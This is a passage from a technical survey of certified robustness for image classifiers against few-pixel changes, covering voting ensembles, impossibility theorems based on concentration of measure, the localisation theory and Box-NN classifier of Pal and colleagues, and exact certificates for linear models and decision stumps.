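Giving a model fewer pixels did not make it faster to train. Each model took 153 seconds on average in the smaller ensemble and 161 in the larger one, presumably because the network still processes a full-size image. Total training time therefore grows roughly in proportion to $T$. At that rate, the 750 models with overlapping groups would take about 32 hours. The 60-model ensemble would take under three minutes if its training were spread over 60 machines.

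The models also do not have to be neural networks. For a weather dataset with 128 features, Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees, which do not work well when inputs are randomly missing, as they are in ablation. Training 31 tree-based models took 278 seconds, compared with 5,210 seconds for an ablation model.

### When one change does not flip a vote

FPA's proof assumes that changing one pixel always flips the vote of the model that sees it. Later work on ensembles that split the training data suggests that this kind of assumption can be very pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack that altered 10% of the data used to train a language model's preferences. The attack succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against single models, depending on the target and settings, but in at most 3% against an ensemble of 20. This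 result covers only one attack, so it does not prove a larger certified radius.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption by computing how many training labels an attacker must flip to move each model's vote to each possible label. From these counts, they find the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, their median certified number of flipped labels with 10 groups of training data was up to 26.5% higher than the standard proof's with 1,000 groups. Their exact results apply to networks of infinite width, and they use looser bounds for ordinary ones.

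The same idea could work for groups of pixels. In the vote of 40 to 8, suppose that 30 of the winner's 40 models keep their votes after any change to just one of their pixels. The attacker can switch the other ten to the runner-up with one pixel each, which makes the count 30 to 18. After that, each pixel reduces the lead by at most one vote on average, because switching one of the 30 robust models reduces the lead by two votes but takes at least two pixels, and switching a model that votes for a third label reduces it by only one vote. Overtaking the winner therefore takes at least 13 more pixels, or 23 in total, so the certified radius rises from 16 to at least 22.

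A verifier would have to establish how robust each model is, but because each model uses only 13 pixels, there would be far fewer combinations to check than for a full image. The larger radius would apply only to changes in the test image, unless the verifier also accounted for how altered training pixels could change the model.

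## When a classifier robust to few-pixel changes can exist

Pal and colleagues start from where real images lie among all possible images, information that the proofs behind voting do not use. They ask what the classes must look like for a classifier of any design to withstand changes to $r$ pixels.

### Why spread-out classes are fragile

Earlier theory gave a discouraging answer. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, describe each class by a probability distribution over $[0,1]^d$, the cube of all possible images. Let $U_y$ be the highest density of class $y$, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. Suppose a classifier gives the label $y$ to at most half the cube by volume, which is true of every label except perhaps one. For a random image from class $y$, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it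 or changes its answer after some change to at most $r$ pixels is at least

$$1 - 2U_y e^{-r^2/d}.$$

For a class that fills the cube evenly, $U_y = 1$. With 784 pixels, the bound is 26% at $r = 28$, 92% at $r = 50$ and 96% at $r = 56$. The number of pixels needed to reach a given bound is a small multiple of $\sqrt{d}$, so its share of the image shrinks as images grow. The bound reaches 96% at 7% of the pixels (56 of 784) in an MNIST-sized image, but at only 0.9% (448 of 50,176) in an ImageNet-sized one.

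The inequality behind this bound comes from Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. Choose any set $B$ of images and draw $x$ uniformly from the cube. If $\text{dist}(x, B)$ is the smallest number of pixel changes that turns $x$ into a member of $B$, then

$$\Pr[\text{dist}(x, B) \ge t] \le \frac{e^{-t^2/d}}{\text{Vol}(B)}.$$

Talagrand proves this by adding one pixel at a time. At each step, an image can reach $B$ either by keeping the new pixel's value and changing only the others, or by using one extra change to set the new pixel to whichever value helps most. The proof bounds the better of these two options.

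To prove the impossibility result, let $B$ be the set of images with a label other than $y$. Its volume is at least one half, so the images more than $r$ pixels from $B$ have a total volume of at most $2e^{-r^2/d}$. Only these images are safe, and a class with a density of at most $U_y$ places a probability of at most $2U_y e^{-r^2/d}$ on them.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a similar result for images with a finite number of grey levels, counting every possible image equally. For $28 \times 28$ grey images, their formula implies that 47 changes can alter the label of more than 99% of the images in any class that contains at most half of all images. They also use a classifier that only adds up brightness to show that no universal limit can be of a smaller order than $\sqrt{d}$.

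For example, suppose a classifier checks whether at least half of the 784 pixels in a random black-and-white image are white. The number of white pixels averages 392 with a standard deviation of 14, so about half the images are within 9 pixels of an even split. Changing 13 pixels can flip the label of nearly two thirds of all the images. The standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels.

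An attacker can sometimes find the harmful changes efficiently, too. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) describes polynomial-time attacks for data whose coordinates are independent, which raise the error from 1% to 99% by changing on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ of the $d$ coordinates.

The pixels in real images are far from independent. Shafahi and colleagues point out that neighbouring MNIST pixels are highly correlated, which makes $U_y$ large and can leave the classes relatively safe. Even under a mild restriction, where a class evenly fills the cube in which every pixel is between 0 and 0.9, $U_y$ is about $10^{36}$ and the bound stays below zero until $r$ reaches 256.

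### Localised classes

Pal and colleagues turn this exception into a definition. A distribution $q$ is $(C, \varepsilon, \delta)$-localised if there is a set $S$ of images with

$$q(S) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

In other words, nearly all the probability lies in a very small part of the cube.

Localisation depends only on volume, unlike concentration of measure, which depends on how one measures distance. Under concentration, which Talagrand's inequality describes, any set holding at least half the probability is close to almost every other point.

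Pal and colleagues illustrate the difference with the uniform distribution on a small cube $[0, a]^d$. The cube's volume is $a^d$, so the distribution becomes more localised as $a$ shrinks. With 784 pixels, the volume is about $10^{-36}$ for $a = 0.9$ and $10^{-236}$ for $a = 0.5$. Concentration in $\ell_0$ distance stays the same, because multiplying every pixel by $a$ does not change how many pixels differ between two images. For every $a$, any set with half the probability is within 56 pixels of at least 96% of the images.

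Small class volumes are not enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose two classes each occupy half of the cube $[0, 0.9]^d$. Both are extremely localised, and the impossibility bound gives no information even at 200 changed pixels. But Talagrand's inequality, applied inside this cube, shows that at least 92% of each class can be moved into the other by changing at most 56 pixels.

### What a robust classifier implies

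Define a classifier's robust error at $r$ as the probability that it mislabels a random image, either as it stands or after some change to at most $r$ pixels. Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$, at least one class is $(C, r^2/d, \delta)$-localised. The argument runs the impossibility proof in reverse:

1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so some class $y$ has a robust error of at most $\delta$.
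2. Let $S$ be the images that keep the label $y$ under every change to at most $r$ pixels. Class $y$ puts a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on $S$.
3. Let $A$ be the region that the classifier labels $y$. Every image in $S$ is more than $r$ pixels from the rest of the cube, which has volume $1 - \text{Vol}(A)$.
4. By Talagrand's inequality, $\text{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-r^2/d}$ with $C = 1/(1 - \text{Vol}(A))$.

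If all classes are equally common, the same result holds for every class, with $\delta$ multiplied by the number of classes and $C$ set to its largest value across the classes.

The constant $C$ depends on the classifier and can be large. If a classifier labels 99% of all possible images "8", then $C = 100$ for that class, and the volume bound exceeds 1 until $r$ reaches 61 on MNIST-sized images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), which develops the theory for Euclidean distance, gives a more extreme example. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% against any attacker. $C$ is then infinite in the pixel version of the theorem, so the theorem implies nothing about how localised the dog images are.

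### What guarantees a robust classifier

The converse needs the classes to be far apart. For each class $y$, choose a set $S_y$ that holds at least $1 - \delta$ of its probability. Write $S^{+t}$ for $S$ widened by $t$ pixels, meaning all images within $t$ changes of $S$. The data are $(r, \delta, \gamma)$-strongly localised if, for every class,

$$q_y\left(\bigcup_{z \neq y} S_z^{+2r}\right) \le \gamma,$$

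so that at most a share $\gamma$ of each class lies within $2r$ pixels of another class's set. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier with a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$ then exists. It gives the label $y$ to the region

$$S_y^{+r} \setminus \bigcup_{z \neq y} S_z^{+r}$$

and an arbitrary label to images outside all these regions.

Suppose an image $x$ from class $y$ is in $S_y$ and more than $2r$ pixels from every other set. After $r$ changes, the new image $x'$ is still within $r$ pixels of $S_y$. It can't also be within $r$ pixels of another set $S_z$, because $x$ would then be within $2r$ pixels of $S_z$. The classifier therefore labels $x'$ correctly. The argument fails only for images outside $S_y$, at most a share $\delta$ of the class, and for images within $2r$ pixels of another set, at most a share $\gamma$.

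This proof doesn't use the volume of the sets, so separation alone is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Separation is also close to necessary. Suppose a robust classifier exists, and let $S_y$ be the images that keep the label $y$ under any $r$ changes. If an image in $S_y$ and one in $S_z$, for a different label $z$, differed at $2r$ pixels or fewer, changing half of those pixels would give an image within $r$ pixels of both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. These sets must therefore be more than $2r$ pixels apart, so a robust classifier can exist only if there are well-separated sets that hold most of each class.

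### How little the volume condition excludes

The table shows the factor $e^{-r^2/d}$ for two image sizes. The volume bound is this factor multiplied by $C$, which is at least 1.

| Changed pixels $r$ | MNIST size, $d = 784$ | ImageNet size, $d = 50{,}176$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| 28 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 56 | 0.018 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.82 |
| 224 | $10^{-28}$ | 0.37 |

Pal and colleagues report a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST for their nearest-box classifier, which corresponds to a robust error of at most 50%. If that error holds for the distribution behind the test set, the theorem implies that some class has at least half its probability on a set of volume at most $0.81C$. But every distribution meets this condition, because the densest 81% of the cube always holds at least 81% of the probability. At 13 pixels, the theorem can rule out a distribution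 only if the robust error is below 19%. At an error of 50%, it can do so only if $r$ is at least 24, or larger if $C$ is well above 1. The bound becomes restrictive only when $r$ is well above $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for MNIST.

A sharper inequality would not help much at this radius, because a classifier can be robust to 13 changed pixels even when the classes are not small. Call a pixel light if its value is above 0.5. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the images with at least 405 light pixels, and another over those with at most 378. These classes fill about 19% and 17% of the cube, and a classifier that checks whether at least 392 pixels are light still labels every image correctly after any 13 changes.

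The same problem weakens Pal and colleagues' argument that ImageNet must be localised because people are robust to changes in a few pixels in its images. They note that the parameters are unknown. Even perfect robustness to 100 changed pixels would imply only that the volume is at most $0.82C$.

Real image classes seem to be far smaller than the theorem requires. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated class volumes for photographs of seeds and food and for AI-generated pictures by fitting a box, rotated to match the main directions of variation, around at least 30,000 images per class. For $48 \times 48$ colour images, which have $n = 6{,}912$ channel values, the average class volume in all three datasets was below $e^{-n}$. This meets the volume condition (with $C = 1$) even for an attacker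 who can change every value in the image, although no classifier can tell the classes apart against such an attacker.

These estimates are rough, because most of the images were altered copies of far fewer originals, and new images could fall outside the boxes. But the volumes would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the condition to be restrictive when an attacker changes only a few pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that Euclidean attacks became easier at higher resolutions, even as the classes took up a shrinking share of the cube, so a small volume is a poor guide to how robust trained networks will be.

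### From separated regions to a classifier

The converse, the more useful half of the theory, supports building a classifier around regions that are far apart in $\ell_0$ distance, but real classes may not have such regions. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST "3" that people read as a "5" after a change to only 20 pixels. In a test on 100 digits, the paper's $\ell_0$ method changed the label people gave in 55% of cases.

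For robustness to 13 pixels, the regions for "3" and "5" must be more than 26 pixels apart, so they have to leave out at least one of those two legible digits. This may not lower certified accuracy, because the altered digits are not in the test set. However, a certificate for 20 or more pixels on the original "3" would guarantee that the classifier also calls the altered image a "3", although people see a "5".

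The theory also gives no method for finding the regions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking strong localisation is generally intractable for real images. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the earlier results for not showing how to verify the condition, locate the sets or estimate their parameters. Vidal co-wrote both this paper and the original theory.

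The existence theorem holds for sets of any shape and for any distance, so the sets need not be boxes. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use ellipsoids for changes measured by Euclidean distance, after a pretrained network has converted each image into features that roughly follow a mixture of bell curves. Pal and colleagues use boxes with sides parallel to the pixel axes because finding the $\ell_0$ distance from an image to such a box takes one pass over the pixels, while finding the distance to an arbitrary set is computationally hard.

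## Box-NN: labelling an image by its nearest box

A box sets an interval from $a_i$ to $b_i$ for every pixel $i$, and contains the images whose pixels all fall within their intervals. Box-NN (NN stands for nearest neighbours) stores $M$ boxes, each with a label. To classify an image, it counts, for each box, the pixels that fall outside their intervals, and returns the label of the box with the lowest count.

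Pal and colleagues use a toy problem with three-pixel images of cats and dogs to get from their existence theorem to this design. They first draw a box around the set that holds each class, and give the box's label to every image within one pixel of it. Images far from both boxes would still get an arbitrary label, so they finally give every image the label of the nearer box.

Drawing a single box around each class can remove the separation that the theorem requires. Suppose one class consists of an all-black and an all-white image, and another of an image with a black left half and a white right half, plus its negative. With 784 pixels, any two images from different classes differ at 392 of them. But every pixel is black in one member of each class and white in the other, so the smallest box around either class is the whole cube of possible images. Using two boxes per class, one for each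 image, restores the separation. Real classes also vary too much for one box, and Box-NN allows any number per class.

### Counting the pixels outside

The $\ell_0$ distance from an image $x$ to a box $B$, the fewest pixel changes that move $x$ into it, is

$$\text{dist}(x, B) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\left[x_i \notin [a_i, b_i]\right].$$

Every image in $B$ differs from $x$ at each pixel where $x_i$ is outside its interval, so the distance is at least this count. Setting each of those pixels to $a_i$ and leaving the rest unchanged produces an image in $B$, so the distance is exactly this count.

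The second half of the proof works because a box puts a separate condition on each pixel, so correcting one pixel can't make another one wrong. In a general set, the allowed values of one pixel may depend on the others. For example, if the set consists of all images that satisfy certain linear equations, finding the distance means finding a solution that changes the fewest pixels. This is the sparsest-solution problem for linear equations, which is NP-hard.

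The proof also holds when the allowed values do not form an interval. A box could accept pixels that are nearly black or nearly white but reject greys, and the same count would give the distance. For colour images, one could count a pixel once if any of its channels is outside that channel's range. Pal and colleagues use a single interval for each value, which takes only two numbers to store.

### Half the difference in distance

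Let $y$ be the label that Box-NN gives to $x$. Write $D_{\text{own}}(x)$ for the distance to the nearest box labelled $y$ and $D_{\text{rival}}(x)$ for the distance to the nearest box with any other label. If an attacker changes $r$ pixels to produce $x'$, the triangle inequality limits how far each distance can move:

$$D_{\text{own}}(x') \le D_{\text{own}}(x) + r, \qquad D_{\text{rival}}(x') \ge D_{\text{rival}}(x) - r.$$

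Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{rival}}(x') - D_{\text{own}}(x') \ge D_{\text{rival}}(x) - D_{\text{own}}(x) - 2r.$$

The label therefore stays the same as long as

$$r < \frac{D_{\text{rival}}(x) - D_{\text{own}}(x)}{2}.$$

The margin is the difference on the right before halving. It is halved because, as in a partition ensemble, one change can hurt the winner and help a rival at the same time.

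Here is an example with six pixels and three boxes:

| Pixel | Value in $x$ | Box A, label "3" | Box B, label "3" | Box C, label "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.3 (outside) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.3 (outside) |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.0 to 0.3 (outside) | 0.0 to 0.4 (outside) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 (outside) | 0.6 to 1.0 (outside) |
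| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 (outside) |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.0 (outside) | 0.5 to 1.0 (outside) | 0.0 to 0.2 (outside) |
| Distance | | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Box A is nearest, so the label is "3". Box B has the same label, so moving closer to it would not change the prediction. The nearest box with a different label is box C, so the margin is $6 - 1 = 5$ and the certificate covers two changed pixels. Three changes are enough to change the label to "5", because setting the first three pixels to 0.2 puts the image at distance 4 from boxes A and B but only 3 from box C.

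#### Where the bound is loose

A change reduces the margin by two only if it takes the pixel out of the winning box's interval and into the rival's. This can't happen if the winner's interval contains the rival's. Suppose box A's intervals at pixels 1 to 4 covered every possible value. The distances for $x$ would be the same, but changing one of those pixels could reduce the margin by only one, because it could bring the image closer to box C but not take it further from box A. Only a change to pixel 5 could still reduce the margin by two. Three changes could reduce the margin of 5 by at most 4, so the label would be safe against three changes instead of two.

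This suggests a sharper certificate. For each rival box, let $n_2$ be the number of pixels at which one change can reduce the winning box's lead over that rival by two. Any $r$ changes reduce that lead by at most $r + \min(r, n_2)$, so the label is safe if this is less than the lead for every rival. Counting $n_2$ takes one more pass over the pixels of each rival box. The gain depends on how many pixels the winning box leaves nearly unconstrained. With a lead of 26, for instance, the sharper certificate covers a thirteenth changed pixel only if $n_2$ is 12 or less.

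The distance to the nearest rival box, $D_{\text{rival}}(x)$, also gives a simple upper limit on robustness. An attacker who makes that many changes can move the image into that box, which changes the label unless the new image is also inside a box labelled $y$. If $x$ is inside one of its own boxes, the certified radius is about half this limit. If $x$ is 20 pixels from its own box and 47 from the nearest rival, the certificate covers 13 changes, but this attack may need 47.

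Pal and colleagues report only certificates and don't attack Box-NN to see how much of this gap is real. An off-the-shelf attack might be a poor test. The pixel counts have zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks have nothing to follow. Sparse-RS needs no gradients, but it sets each new pixel to an extreme value, as does the newer attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. A rival box's interval may lie in the middle of the range and contain neither extreme. An attack written for Box-NN could instead take its values directly from the rival box.

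### One pass over the boxes

To classify an image, Box-NN checks each of its $d$ pixels against an interval in each of $M$ boxes, which takes $Md$ checks. Pal and colleagues do not report $M$. With 1,000 boxes, an MNIST image would need 784,000 checks, and the classifier would store about 1.6 million interval endpoints.

The same distances give both the label and the certificate, and the program only has to store the smallest distance for each label. Box-NN uses no random views, so its certificate is deterministic and it never abstains because a sampled vote is too close. Pal and colleagues call Box-NN lighter than earlier methods, and the operation count supports this for moderate $M$, but they give no running times.

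### What happens in a tie

The theorem requires $r$ to be strictly less than half the margin, but Pal and colleagues also count an image as certified when $r$ equals half the margin in the definition of certified accuracy they use for training and evaluation. This raises the largest certified $r$ by one pixel when the margin is even and makes no difference when it is odd.

The looser rule can certify one pixel too many. In the six-pixel example, suppose box C allowed values from 0.3 to 0.6 at pixel 6. The image would then be 5 pixels from box C and 1 from box A, a margin of 4. The theorem would certify one changed pixel, and the looser rule would certify two. But if an attacker set pixels 1 and 2 to 0.2, the image would be 3 pixels from both boxes. The label could then change, depending on how the program breaks ties, which the definition of Box-NN doesn't specify.

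A fixed tie rule would recover some of these pixels. If ties go to the smaller label, as in a partition ensemble, the certified radius is

$$\min_{z \neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{D_z(x) - D_{\text{own}}(x) - \mathbb{1}[z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $D_z(x)$ is the distance to the nearest box labelled $z$. An even margin then loses a pixel only against a rival that would win the tie.

Applying the strict rule would lower the published certified radii by at most one pixel. Pal and colleagues report median radii of 13 on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST. If they used the looser rule, at least half the MNIST test images have the right label and a margin of at least 26, which certifies 12 pixels under the theorem. The strict median is then 13 if at least half have the right label and a margin of 27 or more, and 12 otherwise. For Fashion-MNIST, it is 21 or 22. At any radius $r$, the strict certified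 accuracy lies between the reported values at $r$ and $r + 1$.

The formulas do not show which rule produced the published figures. Pal and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and ML Anthology's *TMLR 2024* lists code for it. Anyone with the trained boxes could settle the MNIST question by counting the test images whose margin is exactly 26.

### Learning the boxes

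The certificate is valid for any set of boxes, but it is useful only if images are close to boxes with the right label and far from all others. Pal and colleagues start with the certified accuracy on $N$ training images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_j) = y_j]\cdot\mathbb{1}[R(x_j) \ge r],$$

where $f$ is Box-NN and $R$ is half the margin. This is much easier to compute than the accuracy under the worst attack.

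Pal and colleagues want to improve the boxes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves every interval end a little in the direction that raises the objective. This cannot work with the original objective, because a tiny move almost never changes which pixels are inside their intervals. Even when it does, the image's radius might not cross the threshold $r$. They therefore replace the objective piece by piece.

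#### Average radius and a soft minimum

Integrating certified accuracy over all values of $r$ removes the threshold. Each correctly classified image then contributes its radius $R(x_j)$, and each misclassified image contributes zero, so training maximizes the average certified radius. Any increase in an image's margin now counts, but the objective no longer favours a particular attack size. Two images with radii of 10 and 10 contribute the same total as two with radii of 20 and 0, although certified accuracy at 10 pixels is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

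The margin depends only on the nearest box and the nearest rival. An image would therefore update two boxes at each step and leave the others alone, which makes training extremely slow. Pal and colleagues replace each minimum by a weighted average of the distances $c_1, \dots, c_M$, with the largest weights on the nearest boxes:

$$\min\nolimits_\tau(c_1, \dots, c_M) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m\,\frac{e^{-\tau c_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau c_j}}.$$

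At $\tau = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the true minimum. For distances of 10, 12 and 30, it equals 17.3 at $\tau = 0$ and 10.24 at $\tau = 1$. Pal and colleagues call this step crucial for performance, but do not give the value of $\tau$.

The weighted average can fall even when a box moves farther away. At $\tau = 1$, moving the box at distance 12 to 13 lowers the average from 10.24 to 10.14, because the box loses weight faster than its distance grows. Training to bring an image closer to its own boxes therefore pulls in the nearest ones but can push others away. This may help boxes specialise in different versions of a digit.

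Sparse gradients have also made other classifiers with built-in certificates hard to train. appliedAI's *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* describes networks whose neurons compute the largest difference between any input and its weight, so only that difference affects the gradient. Smoother distances made training easier, but the results were still suboptimal, and the networks were less accurate than standard ones on unaltered inputs.

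#### The cap and the cone

For many images, a few very distant boxes dominated the objective, so the remaining boxes learned slowly. Pal and colleagues therefore cap each image's certificate at 50. Beyond the cap, increasing the margin does not improve the objective, so images with smaller margins have more influence on each update. The printed formula for the capped quantity subtracts the distances in the wrong order. This is presumably a misprint, because as written the quantity would never be positive and the cap would never apply. The formula also omits the division by two, so it is unclear whether the cap applies to the margin or to half of it.

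The distances still consist of yes-or-no tests, which are flat almost everywhere. For training, Pal and colleagues replace each test by the distance from the pixel's value to its interval,

$$\max(a_i - x_i, 0) + \max(x_i - b_i, 0).$$

Its graph is zero inside the interval and rises in a straight line on either side. A pixel of 0.9 with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6 now contributes 0.3 instead of 1, and raising the upper end to 0.61 lowers the contribution to 0.29, a change that gradient ascent can use.

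With the cones in place, training measures the total change in brightness needed to enter the box, not the number of pixels that must change. Fifty pixels that each miss their intervals by 0.02 add up to 1.0, about the same as one pixel that misses by the whole range, although their $\ell_0$ distance is 50 times as large. The cap of 50 likewise limits a difference in brightness. This mismatch can leave the boxes poorly suited to few-pixel attacks, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, because the final classifier goes back to counting pixels.

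#### Mistakes and starting points

In the average-radius objective, a misclassified image contributes zero, so small changes to the boxes don't improve the objective when they only bring the image closer to the right label. Pal and colleagues instead use the image's margin, which is the lead of the wrong label, multiplied by $-1$, so that training tries to shrink that lead.

To start training, Pal and colleagues pick $M$ training images at random and build a box around each, from 0.1 below to 0.1 above the value of every pixel. Each box starts with the label of its image. These boxes make a working classifier from the start, whereas boxes with random intervals would probably be far from all images and of little use for identifying any class.

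Starting with narrow boxes may also help because the cone is flat inside the interval. When an image's pixel value falls inside a rival's interval, it provides no gradient to move the interval away from that value. If all intervals started wide, this would happen at most pixels. Narrow intervals leave more pixel values outside, where the cone slopes and provides a gradient.

### Boxes compared with single images

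If every box is a single training image, Box-NN becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier under $\ell_0$ distance, which gives an image the label of the training image that differs from it in the fewest pixels. The same robustness proof applies, because the triangle inequality also holds for distances between single images.

This classifier works much better on images with only black and white pixels than on images with grey levels. In black-and-white images, the number of differing pixels equals the squared Euclidean distance, so both distances pick the same neighbour. With grey levels, a tiny difference in a pixel counts as much as a large one. Two photographs of the same scene under slightly different lighting may differ at every pixel, which puts them as far apart as an all-black and an all-white image. MNIST is less affected because its backgrounds are mostly pure black, but the grey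 edges of the strokes still add many trivial differences.

Intervals remove these differences. Before training, Box-NN is a nearest-neighbour classifier on $M$ random images that ignores differences of up to 0.1. Training can then widen the intervals at pixels where images of a class vary, and keep them narrow where the class differs from others. Widening every interval would not help, because it would also bring images closer to the boxes of other classes. A pixel whose interval runs from 0 to 1 adds nothing to an image's distance from that box.

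Learned boxes can also replace many stored examples. Comparing one image with all 60,000 MNIST training images takes about 47 million pixel comparisons, 60 times as many as 1,000 boxes need. Older classifiers save work similarly by learning a small set of representative points, or prototypes, and a box is a prototype with a separate tolerance for every pixel.

### Why richer images are harder

Pal and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that axis-aligned boxes are hard to learn. Their training tricks worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but they say the task becomes harder on more complicated datasets because the boxes must line up with the pixel axes.

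A box cannot represent a relationship between pixels. Suppose a class contains images in which a patch of wall is one uniform shade, anywhere from black to white. The pixels in the patch always match, but a single box around these images has to allow every value at each pixel, so it also contains patches of random noise. Five boxes with intervals 0.2 wide would describe the patch well. If an image has ten such patches whose brightness varies independently, covering all the combinations takes $5^{10}$ boxes, or nearly ten million.

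Shifting an object in a photograph by a few pixels also changes the values along every edge and throughout any textured area. MNIST avoids much of this problem because its digits are centred and similar in size.

Neural networks handle such variation by computing features that each depend on many pixels. Putting the boxes in their feature space, as Emmanouilidis and colleagues do with ellipsoids for Euclidean changes, would break the $\ell_0$ certificate, because one changed pixel can alter every feature. The number of features outside their intervals would then no longer limit how many pixels the attacker changed. The proof would need a bound on how many features each pixel can affect, but features that depend on few pixels are the least able to capture shapes.

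Pal and colleagues hope to use richer regions, which would be easier to learn but would make distances slower to calculate. ML Anthology's *Pal, Ambar* lists one later paper, from 2025, on safe and unsafe image corruptions, so they do not seem to have published this extension. There also seem to be no independent tests of Box-NN from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from its designers' experiments on two sets of small greyscale images.

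## Additive models, trees and truncated sums

Box-NN's certificate is a lower bound, so an image may withstand more pixel changes than the certificate guarantees. For some simpler classifiers, the exact number can be computed. If a classifier's score is a sum with one term per pixel, finding the worst attack takes little more than sorting the pixels by how much changing each one can hurt the score.

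### Adding up the largest drops

A linear classifier for two labels, say "3" and "5", computes the score

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

and answers "3" if the score is positive. To lower the score as much as possible at one pixel, an attacker sets the pixel to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if its weight is negative. The largest possible drop at pixel $i$ is therefore

$$c_i = \begin{cases} w_i x_i & \text{if } w_i \ge 0,\\ |w_i|\,(1 - x_i) & \text{if } w_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

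Changing one pixel does not affect what the others add to $F(x)$, so the best attack on $r$ pixels changes the ones that can lower $F(x)$ the most. The label is safe if $F(x)$ is greater than the sum of those $r$ drops. Otherwise, changing those pixels is a working attack.

Here is an example with five pixels and $b = 1$:

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
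| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 (set to 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 (set to 0) |
| 3 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 1.6 (set to 1) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 (set to 0) |
| 5 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 (set to 1) |

The score is 3.8. The worst single change lowers it to 2.0, the worst two to 0.4 and the worst three to −0.6, so the certified radius is exactly 2. With ten labels, one repeats the calculation for the score difference between the winning label and each other label and takes the smallest radius.

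One large weight can remove this robustness. If the weight of pixel 3 were −6 instead of −2, the score would still be positive, at 3.0, but turning that one dark pixel white would lower it by 4.8 and change the label. Raising the weight of pixel 1 from 2 to 6 would not make this image easier to attack. The score would rise to 7.4, setting the pixel to 0 would still leave 2.0, and the radius would still be 2. But the larger weight would make images of a "5" in which pixel 1 is dark easier to attack, because whitening that pixel would add 6 to the score.

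Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, saw this effect when they trained two linear classifiers to tell a "2" from a "6" on MNIST. Both mislabelled 1.5% of the test images, but the one trained with a penalty that favours a few large weights was much easier to fool than the one trained with a penalty that favours many small weights.

### Sums of one-pixel decisions

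A decision stump compares one pixel with a threshold and adds one of two numbers to the score. Several stumps may use the same pixel, and together they form a step function $g_i$ of its value. The total score is $\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, so the same rule applies, with

$$c_i = g_i(x_i) - \min_{v} g_i(v).$$

The lowest step may lie in the middle of the range. Suppose a pixel adds 0.5 to the score when its value is below 0.3, −0.4 when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.6 when it is above 0.7. If the pixel is white, the worst change is to mid-grey. Trying only black and white would miss this change, but trying one value per step is enough.

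Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give this rule for stumps in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. The rule's running time grows with the number of stumps plus $d \log d$ for sorting. They also prove that exact verification is NP-complete for every $\ell_p$ budget with $0 < p < \infty$, including the usual $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets.

The problem is easier when the limit is on the number of pixels changed, because every change counts the same. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, moving a pixel across a distant threshold uses more of the budget than moving it across a near one, so the attacker has to weigh the size of each change against how much it lowers the score. With a budget of 10, one change of size 6 that lowers the score by 7 is worse than two changes of size 5 that each lower it by 5. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under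 a weight limit, and Wang and colleagues' proof turns any knapsack problem into a set of stumps. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the problem is easy again, because each pixel can change up to the limit regardless of the others.

Wang and colleagues tested the $\ell_0$ rule on two-class tasks, with 20 stumps per model:

| Task | Error on unaltered images | Error after the worst one-pixel change | Average radius |
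|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 1.68% | 4.50% | 3.33 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 4.52% | 26.43% | 1.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 7.50% | 16.35% | 2.09 |

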